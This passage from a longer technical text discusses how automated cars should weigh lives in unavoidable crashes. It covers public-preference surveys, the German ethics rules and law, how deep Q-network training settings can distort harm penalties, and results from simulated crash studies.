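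In the fifth survey, average support for a law that forces cars to sacrifice their passengers was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues put 189 people in a virtual-reality car and had them choose between two lanes. When one lane held one adult and the other held two, four or six, at most 12 of the 189 drove into the larger group. Participants also spared children over adults and adults over elderly people. Most participants drove onto a pavement and hit one person there to avoid a larger group on the road.

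In the trials on self-sacrifice, one lane led over a cliff and a group of people stood in the other. About half of the participants chose the cliff even when the group was smallest. In the model that best fitted the overall results, participants switched to the cliff when the group grew from four people to five. However, some participants said afterwards that they had driven into the group because the car seemed too slow to kill anyone and they expected only injuries. The results make these participants look more selfish than they were, because they were weighing their own certain death against other people's injuries.

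The largest study is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues. Visitors to a website judged pairs of crash outcomes that varied in features such as the number, age, sex and social status of the victims. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was among the weakest. Preferences varied by region, and a group of mostly Asian countries favoured the young much less. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, so the sample doesn't represent national populations despite its size.

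In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray challenged the interpretation of these results. The Moral Machine made people choose which victim to spare. When participants could also say that the car should treat both victims the same, large majorities chose that option for age, gender and status. A forced choice can show which victim people would rather spare, but not whether they want a car to act on that preference.

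### From preferences to weights

These studies support values of the multiplier m on both sides of 3.1, where the car in the parked-car example switches from steering to hitting the pedestrian. Faulhaber and colleagues found that people would sacrifice one passenger for five pedestrians but not for four, which suggests that a passenger counts between four and five times as much as a pedestrian. At m = 4.5, the car hits the pedestrian, because steering then carries a penalty of 65. But about half of the same participants switched at the smallest number, which suggests an m of 2 or less, and at that value the car steers. Surveys of buyers would support a much higher m than surveys about what is moral.

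The scenarios also leave out the uncertainty a network has to deal with, as Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge of their own surveys. A person who would not accept certain death to save one stranger might well accept a 0.5% risk of death to spare the stranger a 2% risk, but none of these studies included such a choice.

There is a practical argument for giving buyers what they want. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that if a law requires impartial cars and people refuse to buy them, the delay in adoption could lead to more deaths than the rule prevents. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, automated cars would prevent 900 of those deaths, and an impartial setting would prevent another 5. Delaying the switch by one year would then allow 900 deaths, as many as the impartial setting would prevent in 180 years.

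These numbers make the argument strong, but it depends on people acting as they said they would. The surveys date from 2015, when almost nobody could ride in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues didn't expect the attitudes to be permanent. The argument also applies less to robotaxis, where passengers buy only a ride and may never ask about the crash settings.

People's preferences seem most useful for testing whether the public would accept a rule supported by other arguments. They are a poor basis for setting the weights. When people answer as car buyers, they consider only the occupants' side of the conflict, though they are pedestrians on other days. And the fact that most people prefer to spare the young is no reason for an old person to accept less protection.

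### What the German rules exclude

Germany has gone further than surveys and written some of these limits into law. In 2016, its transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and a bishop, under a former constitutional court judge. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, three of which deal with unavoidable crashes:

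- Rule 7 puts human life first. Cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 states that nobody can fully standardise a choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

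Rule 9 seems to forbid counting victims and then allow it. The commission explains that a programmer, unlike the person in a trolley problem, doesn't know who the victims will be. A rule that minimises the number of victims can be in everyone's interest beforehand, provided it lowers the risk to every road user equally. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination. The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can only reduce the number of deaths.

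The condition that everyone benefits equally is very strict. A policy of steering into the parked car spares pedestrians a 2% risk of death and adds a 0.5% risk for occupants. People benefit from it if they are more than a quarter as likely to be the pedestrian as the occupant in such a crash. That probably includes many people, but not those who drive everywhere. Even those who benefit don't benefit equally.

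The commission also worried about leaving the choice to programmers. In its example, a car on a hillside road must either drive over a cliff or hit children playing ahead. A human driver can decide whether to give up their own life, but in an automated car somebody else has already decided for the occupant. This concern could support a knob, although the commission didn't propose one. It held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, and that self-protection doesn't automatically rank below protecting the innocent. But the last part of rule 9 prevents occupants from having unlimited priority over bystanders.

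Germany's 2021 road traffic law made part of this binding for driverless cars. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. The bill's explanatory notes reject detailed rules for individual dilemmas because any list would be incomplete. The provision doesn't repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims or its protection for people who are not involved.

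The transport ministry's ordinance on autonomous cars, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), requires a car to avoid hitting other people if it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. If the car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of other people, it must not put its occupants' protection ahead of theirs.

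| Reward design | Under the German texts |
|---|---|
| Weights by age, gender or health | Excluded |
| Extra weight for occupants (m above 1) | Excluded when the car would save its occupants by endangering other lives |
| Exchange rate between injury and property | Conflicts with rule 7 whenever cheaper repairs outweigh an injury |
| Extra weight for vulnerable road users | Not expressly excluded |
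| Equal weights, added up over people | Open; the commission had doubts about offsetting victims |
| Maximin over people | Open |

The third row affects even an equal-weights car. With Monfort and Mueller's risks, that car hits the pedestrian because doing so saves €19,000 in repairs, which rule 7 forbids. The pedestrian and the occupant each face a 0.5% risk of death, so ranking life first leaves a tie. The car would then steer because the pedestrian's risk of serious injury is higher. The commission saw problems with giving people absolute priority over property, since damage to a tanker could cause an oil spill and damage to a power grid could black out a city. But it considered the rule workable and likely to reduce harm in most cases, so it kept it.

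The ordinance's two requirements also don't clearly settle the parked-car example. The duty to swerve applies only if the manoeuvre doesn't endanger the occupants, and the ordinance sets no threshold for danger, so it's unclear whether a small risk, such as 0.5%, counts. The ban on putting occupants first most clearly covers a car that swerves away from a truck and into a cyclist, but it may not cover a car that brakes in its own lane and hits a pedestrian when it could have swerved.

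Whether the injury risk curve should include age is also an open question. Older pedestrians are more likely to die at a given speed, so including age would raise their expected harm and give them more protection. The law forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics, but an age-adjusted probability isn't obviously a weight. The commission prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", which seems to rule out adjusting for age. Using a single curve for all pedestrians is the safer way to comply with both texts, although it will underestimate the danger to some of them.

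## Training the network on rare crashes and large penalties

The reward function determines which policy is best, including whom the car should protect in a crash. The network has to learn that policy from simulated crashes, and several training settings change how much each harm counts during learning. If a designer leaves one of these settings at a software library's default, it can override the weight they chose for a death.

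### The training loop

A deep Q-network starts with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so its first Q-values are meaningless. Training then repeats six steps:

1. The agent observes the state. With a probability called the exploration rate, it picks a manoeuvre at random. Otherwise it takes the one with the highest Q-value.
2. The simulator computes the reward and the next state.
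3. The program stores the state, manoeuvre, reward and next state as one transition in a replay buffer. Once the buffer is full, new transitions overwrite the oldest.
4. The program draws a minibatch, a small random sample of transitions, from the buffer.
5. For each transition, it computes a target, which is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next manoeuvre. If the episode ended there, the target is the reward alone.
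6. It adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the squared difference between the network's estimates and the targets.

Suppose the car brakes hard for one step and gets a reward of −1 for the discomfort. In the next state, the best manoeuvre has a Q-value of −30, and the discount factor is 0.99. The target is then −1 + 0.99 · (−30) = −30.7. If the network's estimate for braking was −20, the error is −10.7 and the squared error is about 114. The update lowers the estimate a little towards −30.7 and also changes the estimates for similar states.

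Vakili and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 256 units each. Their buffer held 100,000 transitions, each minibatch contained 64, and the discount factor was 0.99. The exploration rate fell from 1.0 to 0.05 over 400,000 steps. They trained the network until the average total reward per episode stopped improving over 500,000 steps.

The buffer is used because consecutive steps are so similar. At 20 steps a second, a rate assumed from here on, the braking car in the parked-car example takes about 23 steps to reach the pedestrian, and the state changes little from one step to the next. Random draws mix steps from many crashes. They also prevent a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If moving left looks best, nearly all new data comes from the left, which can trap the network in a poor policy. However, stored data can become outdated, according to *Deep Reinforcement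 Learning* (2026).

The targets in step 5 come from the target network, an older copy of the network being trained. Without it, every update would also change the targets. Vakili and colleagues refreshed the copy every 1,000 updates and found that this made divergence less likely, though changes to the learning rate or the minibatch size still caused minor instabilities.

### Exploration and forgotten dangers

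Random exploration rarely produces a sustained manoeuvre. With nine commands, the chance of choosing full braking eight times in a row is one in 43 million, so early in training the car mostly switches rapidly between commands. Holding each command for several steps helps. Mnih and colleagues did this in their Atari games, mainly to save computing time. If the car holds each command for eight steps, or 0.4 seconds, it makes only three choices before the crash, which gives 729 possible sequences. But the car can't correct its steering during each 0.4-second hold.

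Once exploration falls, a network that has learned to steer into the parked car rarely hits the pedestrian, and the crashes that taught it to steer gradually drop out of the buffer. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that agents tend to forget catastrophic states under a new policy and then periodically return to them. To prevent this, they trained a second model to predict the probability of an imminent catastrophe and subtracted that probability as a penalty. This suits ordinary driving, but in an unavoidable crash the penalty is nearly the same for every manoeuvre, like a flat collision penalty.

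Forgetting can happen while the agent's score still improves. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues measured the spread of Q-values across manoeuvres in a given state. A large spread means that the choice of manoeuvre matters a lot. They trained five deep Q-networks for simulated motorway driving on a fixed exploration schedule and tested them in four hand-built scenes with little room to escape. The spread grew for about 1,000 episodes and then shrank, although the average reward kept rising. Another five networks, which reduced exploration only when their reward improved, retained the spread better and scored about as well.

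This result is preliminary because it comes from so few networks. A smaller spread between the manoeuvres' learned values doesn't by itself change which manoeuvre ranks first, but it leaves less room for error. If the learned gap between hitting the pedestrian and hitting the parked car shrinks from 21 points to 2, a small estimation error can reverse the choice. A designer can guard against this by reserving part of the replay buffer for crashes that followed each of the main manoeuvres.

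### Clipping the rewards

Atari games have very different scoring systems, so Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This let them use the same learning rate for all seven games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish rewards of different sizes. Later versions limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so only values inside that range keep their size.

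On the scale of the parked-car example, the penalty is 1,000 points for a death and 1 point for a dented door worth €1,000. After clipping, both penalties are 1. The expected penalties of 51 for hitting the pedestrian and 30 for hitting the parked car also become 1, so the discount factor determines the agent's choice. The braking car reaches the pedestrian after about 23 steps, and the steering car reaches the parked car after about 19. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties discounted to the start are about 0.79 and 0.83, so the agent hits the pedestrian because that crash happens a fifth of a second later.

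Penalties too small to be clipped make the problem worse. Suppose the reward also subtracts 0.1 points for every step of harsh braking, to keep passengers comfortable. Twenty-three steps of braking would then subtract 2.3 points, more than twice the clipped penalty for any crash. The agent would learn not to brake, and would hit the pedestrian at 60 km/h instead of 26. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same effect for positive rewards. If all of them are larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it is rewarded rather than how much.

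Dividing all rewards by 1,000 is safer because it keeps their ratios. The penalty for a death is then 1 point, but the penalty for €1,000 of damage is only 0.001, and the network may not be accurate enough to learn such small differences. Pop-Art instead tracks the average and spread of the targets during training and rescales the targets as these change. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested it on Atari games and measured the typical size of the updates in each game. Across 95% of the games, these sizes varied by a factor of less than 100 with Pop-Art, compared with almost 10,000 with clipping and more than a million with neither. Overall performance was about the same as with clipping, but the agents could distinguish large rewards from small ones.

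### Harm that comes later

A car that glances off one obstacle may hit a person a moment later. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps a second, the penalty for harm two seconds in the future is multiplied by 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, so a 1,000-point penalty for a death counts as only 669 points.

The discount applies per step, so its effect also depends on how many steps the simulator runs each second. If a programmer halves the rate to 10 steps a second to save computing time, two seconds contain only 20 steps, and the discounted penalty for the same death is 818 points. To keep the discount per second unchanged, the programmer must square the factor, which gives about 0.98.

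In the parked-car example, the two penalties are far enough apart that, with a discount factor of 0.99, hitting the pedestrian would score better only if the harm to her came at least 53 steps, or about 2.7 seconds, later than the collision with the parked car. When the penalties are closer, a much shorter delay can change the choice. For example, a penalty of 31 falls below an immediate penalty of 30 after only four steps.

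For episodes that contain only the crash, the simplest choice is a discount factor of 1. The total reward stays finite because every episode ends within seconds, and each harm keeps its full weight. The choice is harder for longer episodes. Vakili and colleagues found that their agent focused on avoiding immediate collisions at the expense of longer-term goals when the factor was too low, and was sometimes so cautious that it barely made progress when the factor was too high. A factor that suits ordinary driving may therefore undervalue a second collision, which is a reason to train the crash policy separately.

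### Learning from rare deaths

Sampled outcomes are noisy in the parked-car example because the pedestrian dies in only 2% of the runs where the car brakes straight. How many crashes does the network need to learn that steering is better?

The answer depends on the variance of the penalty, which is the average squared penalty minus the square of the average. Repair costs are the same in every run, so they add nothing to it:

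| | Brake straight | Brake and steer |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty for harm to people | 50 | 10 |
| Average squared penalty | 0.02 · 1,000² + 0.30 · 100² = 23,000 | 0.005 · 1,000² + 0.05 · 100² = 5,500 |
| Variance | 23,000 − 50² = 20,500 | 5,500 − 10² = 5,400 |

After n crashes of each kind, the difference between the two average penalties has a standard error (its typical random error) of √((20,500 + 5,400)/n). The true difference, including repairs, is 51 − 30 = 21 points. A common rule of thumb asks for a difference of at least two standard errors, which gives

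n = 4 · 25,900 / 21² ≈ 235

So the comparison takes about 235 crashes of each kind, which include only about five pedestrian deaths and one occupant death. It takes far more crashes when the penalties are closer. If the designer halves both human weights, the penalties become 26 and 25, and the same calculation gives 25,900 crashes of each kind.

These numbers apply to a single starting position and a program that only has to compare two averages, whereas a network learns from noisy minibatches. If the buffer contained only crashes with straight braking, about one transition in 1,150 would record a death, so a death would appear in roughly one of every 18 minibatches of 64 transitions. Each death would pull the network's estimate down sharply, and the estimate would drift back up over the minibatches in between.

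A reward based on expected harm removes this noise. At these speeds, the simulator subtracts 51 points every time the car hits the pedestrian and 30 every time it hits the parked car, so one crash of each kind is enough to rank them. The penalty still varies with starting speed and position, but the network should learn from those differences.

Many programs replace the squared error with the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors but grows only linearly for large ones. This keeps unusual data from dominating the updates, but with a crash reward the unusual data are the deaths, so the loss also reduces the effect of the few deaths that are sampled.

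When outcomes are sampled and the Huber loss switches to linear growth at an error of 1 point, a common choice, even unlimited training gives the wrong Q-values. The estimate for braking straight settles near −1.5, because in 68% of runs the pedestrian escapes serious harm and the only penalty is 1 point for repairs. The estimate for steering settles near −20.1, which is also close to the penalty for repairs alone. The car therefore brakes straight and hits the pedestrian, although the average penalty is 51 for braking straight and 30 for steering.

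Either of two changes fixes this example. With expected-harm rewards, the outcome no longer varies, so both losses lead to the same estimates. Dividing the sampled rewards by 1,000 also works, because the errors at the correct estimates are then below 1, where the Huber loss is the same as the squared error. The squared error may be the better choice in any case. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) compared training set-ups on 60 Atari games and found that squared error with the Adam optimiser, a method for adjusting the parameters, was overwhelmingly better than the Huber loss with the older RMSProp optimiser. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better, so the advantage depended on combining squared error with Adam.

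### Overestimated Q-values

Step 5 of the training loop uses the highest Q-value in the next state. All the Q-values are estimates that contain errors, and the highest is more likely than the others to be too high. In a crash, a Q-value that is too high means the network underestimates harm.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite a formula for the size of this effect. If the errors are random and evenly spread between −e and e, the target is too high by up to

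γ · e · (m − 1)/(m + 1)

where m is the number of manoeuvres. The full amount arises when all the manoeuvres are equally good. With nine manoeuvres, errors of up to 10 points and a discount factor of 0.99, it comes to 7.9 points. With two manoeuvres, it is 3.3.

Overestimation can change the car's choice only if it raises some Q-values more than others. The target for a manoeuvre that ends the episode is just its reward, with no maximum over the next step's Q-values to inflate it, so the network can favour putting off a collision. Suppose the penalty for hitting the parked car now is 30 points, while carrying on leads to a crash with a penalty of 36. If the network overestimates the value of carrying on by 7.9, that penalty looks like about 28, and the car carries on into the worse crash. The errors can build up over several steps, because each inflated estimate becomes part of the target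 for the step before.

Double DQN uses one network to choose the next manoeuvre and the other to evaluate it:

target = r + γ · Q_target(s′, a*), where a* is the manoeuvre with the highest Q_online(s′, a′)

Q_online is the network being trained, and Q_target is an older copy of it. Suppose that in the earlier update, Q_target estimates −30 for steering next and −35 for braking, while Q_online rates braking highest. Ordinary DQN uses Q_target's highest value, −30, and gets a target of −30.7. Double DQN uses Q_target's value for the action Q_online prefers, which is −35 for braking, and gets about −35.7. With Double DQN, an error inflates the target only if both networks make it.

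In tests by van Hasselt and colleagues, ordinary DQN overestimated its Q-values in all 49 Atari games. In two games with extreme overestimates, the scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 100% is a human player's score. It needs no extra network, but the older copy shares many of the newer network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial.

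### Replaying some crashes more often

In episodes that include ordinary driving, a minibatch may contain no crash at all. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, draw a transition more often when the network's last estimate for it was far from the target. Transition i has the probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α

where p_i is the size of the error plus a small constant, and α sets how strongly the errors matter. At α = 0, all transitions are equally likely. With this method, DQN did better on 41 of 49 Atari games than with uniform draws. Ran, Liang and Liu (2025), in *A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles based on deep Q-networks*, used it for simulated motorway driving because ordinary replay doesn't concentrate on critical moments, and other researchers have built a version that gives priority to accidents.

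Schaul and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to random rewards. In the parked-car example with sampled outcomes, a network that has correctly learned −51 for hitting the pedestrian has an error of 950 points when she dies and 50 when she doesn't. At α = 0.6, which they used, deaths make up about 11% of the replays of this crash instead of 2%.

*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) proves that drawing transitions unevenly has the same average effect as drawing them evenly and minimising a different loss. Here, uneven sampling in effect replaces the squared error with the error to the power of 2.6, which pulls the estimates towards the extreme outcomes. Without a correction, they settle at about −100 for hitting the pedestrian and −59 for hitting the parked car. The car still steers, but the switching point falls from €475,000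 to about €315,000 per death. The sampling has therefore raised the value of a life relative to property by half, without any change to the reward function.

To correct the bias, each update is multiplied by (1/(N · P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions, so frequently drawn transitions get smaller updates. At β = 1, this removes the bias completely. Schaul and colleagues raise β gradually and reach 1 only at the end of training, since they expect a small bias to matter little before then. Continuing to train a crash policy for a while at β = 1 is worthwhile. With expected-harm rewards, the problem disappears in this example, because the errors shrink to zero once the estimates are right.

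### Learning the whole range of outcomes

A Q-value of −30 could mean a certain loss of 30 points or a 3% chance of losing 1,000. Distributional Q-learning distinguishes these cases by training the network to estimate a probability for each possible total reward. One version, C51, limits these totals to evenly spaced values within a fixed range, as *Plasticine* (2025) sets out. The agent still normally chooses the manoeuvre with the best average. Even so, C51 achieved a median Atari score of 178% of the human level, compared with 79% for DQN, according to *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

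The range needs care because it can clip large penalties without anyone noticing. If its lowest value is −50, C51 records every death and serious injury as −50. The average rises to about −16.7 for hitting the pedestrian and −21.7 for hitting the parked car, so the car hits the pedestrian. For this crash, the range has to reach at least −1,020, the total penalty for an occupant's death and the repairs after steering.

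*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) reverses the method by fixing the probabilities and learning the values, so the designer doesn't have to guess their range. This approach can still miss rare deaths. With 50 equally likely values, each represents 2% of outcomes. The pedestrian's 2% risk of death takes up one value, but the occupant's 0.5% risk is too small to appear.

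A designer can give extra weight to the worst outcomes by having the agent compare, for example, the average of the worst 5% for each manoeuvre. In the parked-car example, that average is a penalty of 461 points for braking straight and 210 for steering. Using it is a further moral decision, because it makes a small risk of death count for more than its expected harm. It also requires sampled outcomes. If the reward already contains the expected harm, every crash at a given speed gets the same penalty, and the network can't learn the range of injuries. Using expected harm therefore removes noise but loses the information about rare deaths. It is the better option for a car that chooses by averages.

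### When to use another algorithm

DQN suits a short, fixed list of manoeuvres. Its main advantage for crash research is that it produces a Q-value for each manoeuvre, which a designer can check by hand. In the parked-car example with undiscounted rewards, the network has learned the reward correctly if it gives −51 and −30. If it gives −1.5 and −20.1, something in the training has changed the reward weights.

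A deep Q-network is less suitable when the best response lies between the listed commands, because adding intermediate commands slows training. Five levels of braking and nine steering angles already make 45 manoeuvres. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) can produce continuous commands instead, and researchers have used both to train cars to brake in an emergency.

PPO adjusts a policy directly and limits how far each update can change the probability of a command, typically to 10% or 20%, according to Delavari and colleagues. It learns from recent driving and discards the data, so a rare crash affects only a few updates. SAC keeps past data in a replay buffer, so it can reuse each crash in later updates.

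SAC rewards the agent for varying its choices, and PPO often does too. This bonus helps exploration, but it can offset the penalties for harm. In a two-manoeuvre version of SAC, the odds of choosing one manoeuvre over the other depend on the gap between their Q-values divided by a setting called the temperature. If hitting the pedestrian scores 21 points lower than the alternative and the temperature is 10, the car would still hit the pedestrian in about 11% of crashes. After training, the designer can make the car always take its most likely manoeuvre, but should check that the temperature hasn't distorted what it learned.

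Direct comparisons of algorithms offer little guidance for crashes. Delavari and colleagues found that more than 80% of the CARLA studies they reviewed used methods such as DQN, PPO and SAC that don't learn a model of the world, but this doesn't show which method works best. They list one comparison, in which Pérez-Gil and colleagues trained DQN and DDPG, an older method for continuous control, to follow a route in CARLA. Both learned the task, and DDPG did it better. However, following a route rewards smooth steering, which may not help an algorithm choose between two collisions.

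Noisy sensors may matter more than the choice between these algorithms. In *A Collision Relationship-Based Driving Behavior Decision-Making Method for an Intelligent Land Vehicle*, Yu, Huo and colleagues (2022) gave a deep Q-network a memory of earlier observations so it didn't depend on a single faulty reading. They report that the network drove more safely than an ordinary one through simulated intersections without traffic lights.

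Double DQN with expected-harm rewards, no clipping and a discount factor of 1 is a sensible first choice for the parked-car example. If a crash needs more manoeuvres than Double DQN can be trained to choose between, SAC is a better choice.

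## What trained agents did in simulated crashes

Several research groups have trained agents on dangerous driving scenes. Most report fewer or milder crashes than with a baseline, a simpler way of driving through the same scenes. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the baseline was, how many runs there were and whether the crashes were unavoidable.

### Deep Q-networks in street scenes

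The reward in the study by Vakili and colleagues has four terms. Three penalise injury, passenger risk and damage, and the fourth is a small bonus for progress along the route, which keeps the car from becoming too cautious. The researchers set the weights, whose values they don't give, by expert judgement and trial and error on sample scenes, so that the collision penalties outweighed the bonus.

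After training, the car slowed down before the intersection with the failed traffic lights. When it couldn't avoid a crash, it often had a side impact with another vehicle instead of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. When the cyclist swerved into the car's lane, the car usually braked and steered at once. It still hit the cyclist in some runs, but at a lower speed. The child running into the road was the hardest scene. In most runs the car slowed sharply and tried to steer away, but in a few it was already in the middle of another manoeuvre, such as passing a vehicle, and couldn't respond quickly.

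This caution sometimes made the car brake so abruptly that a following driver might have hit it. The researchers warn that the car could also stop in the middle of an intersection, where other drivers wouldn't expect it, and that an extreme swerve could give the occupants whiplash or cause a second collision.

Vakili and colleagues measured collision rates, impact speeds and estimated injury risk, but they describe the results in words and give no counts. Readers therefore can't tell how large the improvement was, or whether it was more than luck. For example, the reported drop in cyclist injuries could be from 120 to 40 in 200 runs with each policy, which would be convincing, or from 6 to 4 in 20 runs with each. If two policies each had a 25% chance of injuring the cyclist in any run, the first would cause at least two fewer injuries than the second in about three out of ten such 20-run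 comparisons.

Without the reward weights, a reader can't work out how much importance the reward gave each outcome relative to the others, since very different weightings can make a car hit a vehicle instead of a pedestrian. The researchers leave tests of other weights to future work, so the priority on sparing pedestrians might survive large changes to the weights or disappear after a small one.

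The baselines are also weak. In the abstract, the researchers claim an advantage over a conventional collision-avoidance strategy, but in the results they compare the car with one policy trained for efficiency and another rewarded mainly for progress along the route. A car rewarded mostly for progress has little incentive to brake for a child. Beating it shows that collision penalties work, but not that the injury term adds anything. To show that, the researchers would need a comparison with the same network trained with a flat penalty for every collision.

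The results also do not show that total harm fell. A side impact can badly injure the people in the other vehicle, and the researchers say that their car spared pedestrians and cyclists even when this increased the risk to itself or to less vulnerable road users. This may be the right choice, but judging it would require knowing the impact speeds and the number of people in each vehicle.

The same three researchers had already applied an ethical knob to a deep Q-network in *DQN-Based Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Cars in Unavoidable Crashes* (2024). Their later paper cites it as an example of using a reward that includes a probabilistic model of injury or death. The useful result from any trained knob is the setting at which the car changes its choice in each scene.

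### Deep Q-networks that drive from camera images

Two other groups replaced the list of nearby objects with camera images. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a camera at the front of the car and based their reward on the maximin principle. Their agent also replays accidents more often during training. In the CARLA simulator, they found its decisions more stable and easier to interpret than those of a conventional deep Q-network. In a survey, most respondents accepted the decision it made.

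The maximin reward may not be what made decisions more stable, because replaying accidents more often could make a network more consistent whatever its reward. If the conventional network lacked both changes, the comparison can't separate their effects. Testing networks with only one of the two changes would help.

The survey result is also limited evidence of support for the maximin rule, because in the parked-car example both maximin and equal weights make the car steer into the parked car. Someone who accepts that decision may support either rule, or may just prefer hitting an empty car to hitting a person. A survey can test support for maximin only in crashes where the two rules lead to different choices, such as one where sparing the worst-off person means hurting several others, each slightly less badly.

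In *Reinforced Damage Minimization in Critical Events for Self-driving Vehicles*, Merola, Falchi and colleagues (2022) used Double DQN to train an agent that takes over only in an emergency. They tested it on several typical situations that lead to accidents. An image-recognition network already trained for another purpose first extracts features from a single camera's images. The reward combines collision damage with smaller terms for speed, staying on the road and distance covered.

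The car avoided the other vehicle in the vast majority of runs in CARLA. This is a good result for an emergency system, but if the car can usually escape, the test is a poor measure of how it handles unavoidable crashes. The design also needs a way to detect when an emergency has begun. The researchers suggest training another network for this, but a false alarm would put an agent trained for crashes in control of an ordinary drive.

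### Counting people or measuring severity

Porav and Newman trained one policy to minimise the number of people involved in collisions and another to minimise the risk of injury, calculated from the published speed formulas. They then compared both with a car that only brakes in a straight line, using identical scenes. The street-scene study made no such comparison.

The agent uses DDPG, an algorithm that produces continuous steering and braking commands. Its input is small images in which the simulator has already labelled every pixel as car, pedestrian, road or one of ten other classes. The agent uses one network that compresses each image and another that predicts what will come next. The training scenes start between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds before a collision, at speeds of up to 30 m/s (108 km/h), with up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians nearby.

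The table gives average injury risks in percent for the four hardest combinations of time and speed in which the car is going at least 20 m/s:

| Time left and speed | Person at risk | Straight braking | Trained to count people | Trained on severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.40 | 2.46 | 1.09 |
| | Car occupant | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | Pedestrian | 6.08 | 2.86 | 3.49 |
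| | Car occupant | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | Pedestrian | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| | Car occupant | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 s, 30 m/s | Pedestrian | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| | Car occupant | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At 20 m/s, the policy that counts people protects pedestrians better than straight braking, but it raises the risk to car occupants by about a quarter. The same happens when a full second remains before the crash. This fits the policy's reward, which does not account for impact speed. At 20 m/s, the severity policy lowers both risks.

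With half a second left at 30 m/s, the order reverses, and the two risks add up to 3.4% for the policy whose reward counts people and 4.2% for the one trained on severity. The severity reward can't be the cause, because it penalises exactly the risks in the table, and the severity agent could have scored better by driving like the other agent, which has the same controls. Either its training missed the best policy for these scenes, or the test runs happened to favour the other agent. With only one trained policy for each reward, there is no way to tell which.

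Porav and Newman's best-known figure is an improvement of up to 60%. They describe it in their introduction as the reduction in the collision rate for pedestrians and car occupants, and more loosely in their conclusion as an improvement in outcomes in some cases. It isn't the typical reduction in injury. For pedestrians, the severity policy reduces the risk of injury by 80% at 20 m/s with half a second left, but by only 1% at 30 m/s with 0.75 seconds left.

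The percentages are also hard to interpret as a measure of how dangerous an unavoidable crash is. A car travelling at 30 m/s half a second before impact has 15 m to brake. At the study's maximum deceleration of 9.8 m/s², it would still hit a pedestrian at 89 km/h, which carries a 75% risk of death on the German curve. The average of about 6% under straight braking must therefore include many pedestrians the car missed or hit at much lower speeds.

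Straight braking may also have done worse than it should. At 10 m/s with 0.75 seconds left, the car has 7.5 m to stop and needs only 5.1 m at full braking. Yet the baseline left pedestrians with an average risk of 0.26%, which on the same curve requires an impact of at least 11 km/h. Perhaps the simulated brakes took time to act, or the car hit someone other than the pedestrian it was braking for. The trained agents' advantage over a car that braked fully at once could be smaller than in the tables.

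The two researchers also compare their severity policy with an earlier agent by Chae and colleagues, which could brake at three strengths but not steer. With 0.9 seconds left, the severity policy had a collision rate of 1.4%, and the earlier agent had a rate of 61.3%. This difference doesn't show that the newer training method is better, because the earlier agent couldn't swerve and drove in a simpler simulation.

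Computing time is a practical limit. The agent needed about 100 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics processor. At 20 m/s with half a second left, the car covers 2 of the remaining 10 m in 100 milliseconds. Porav and Newman also assume that nobody else brakes or swerves. They recorded crashes into poles and walls but don't report how often a swerve ended in such a crash.

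### Braking between two vehicles

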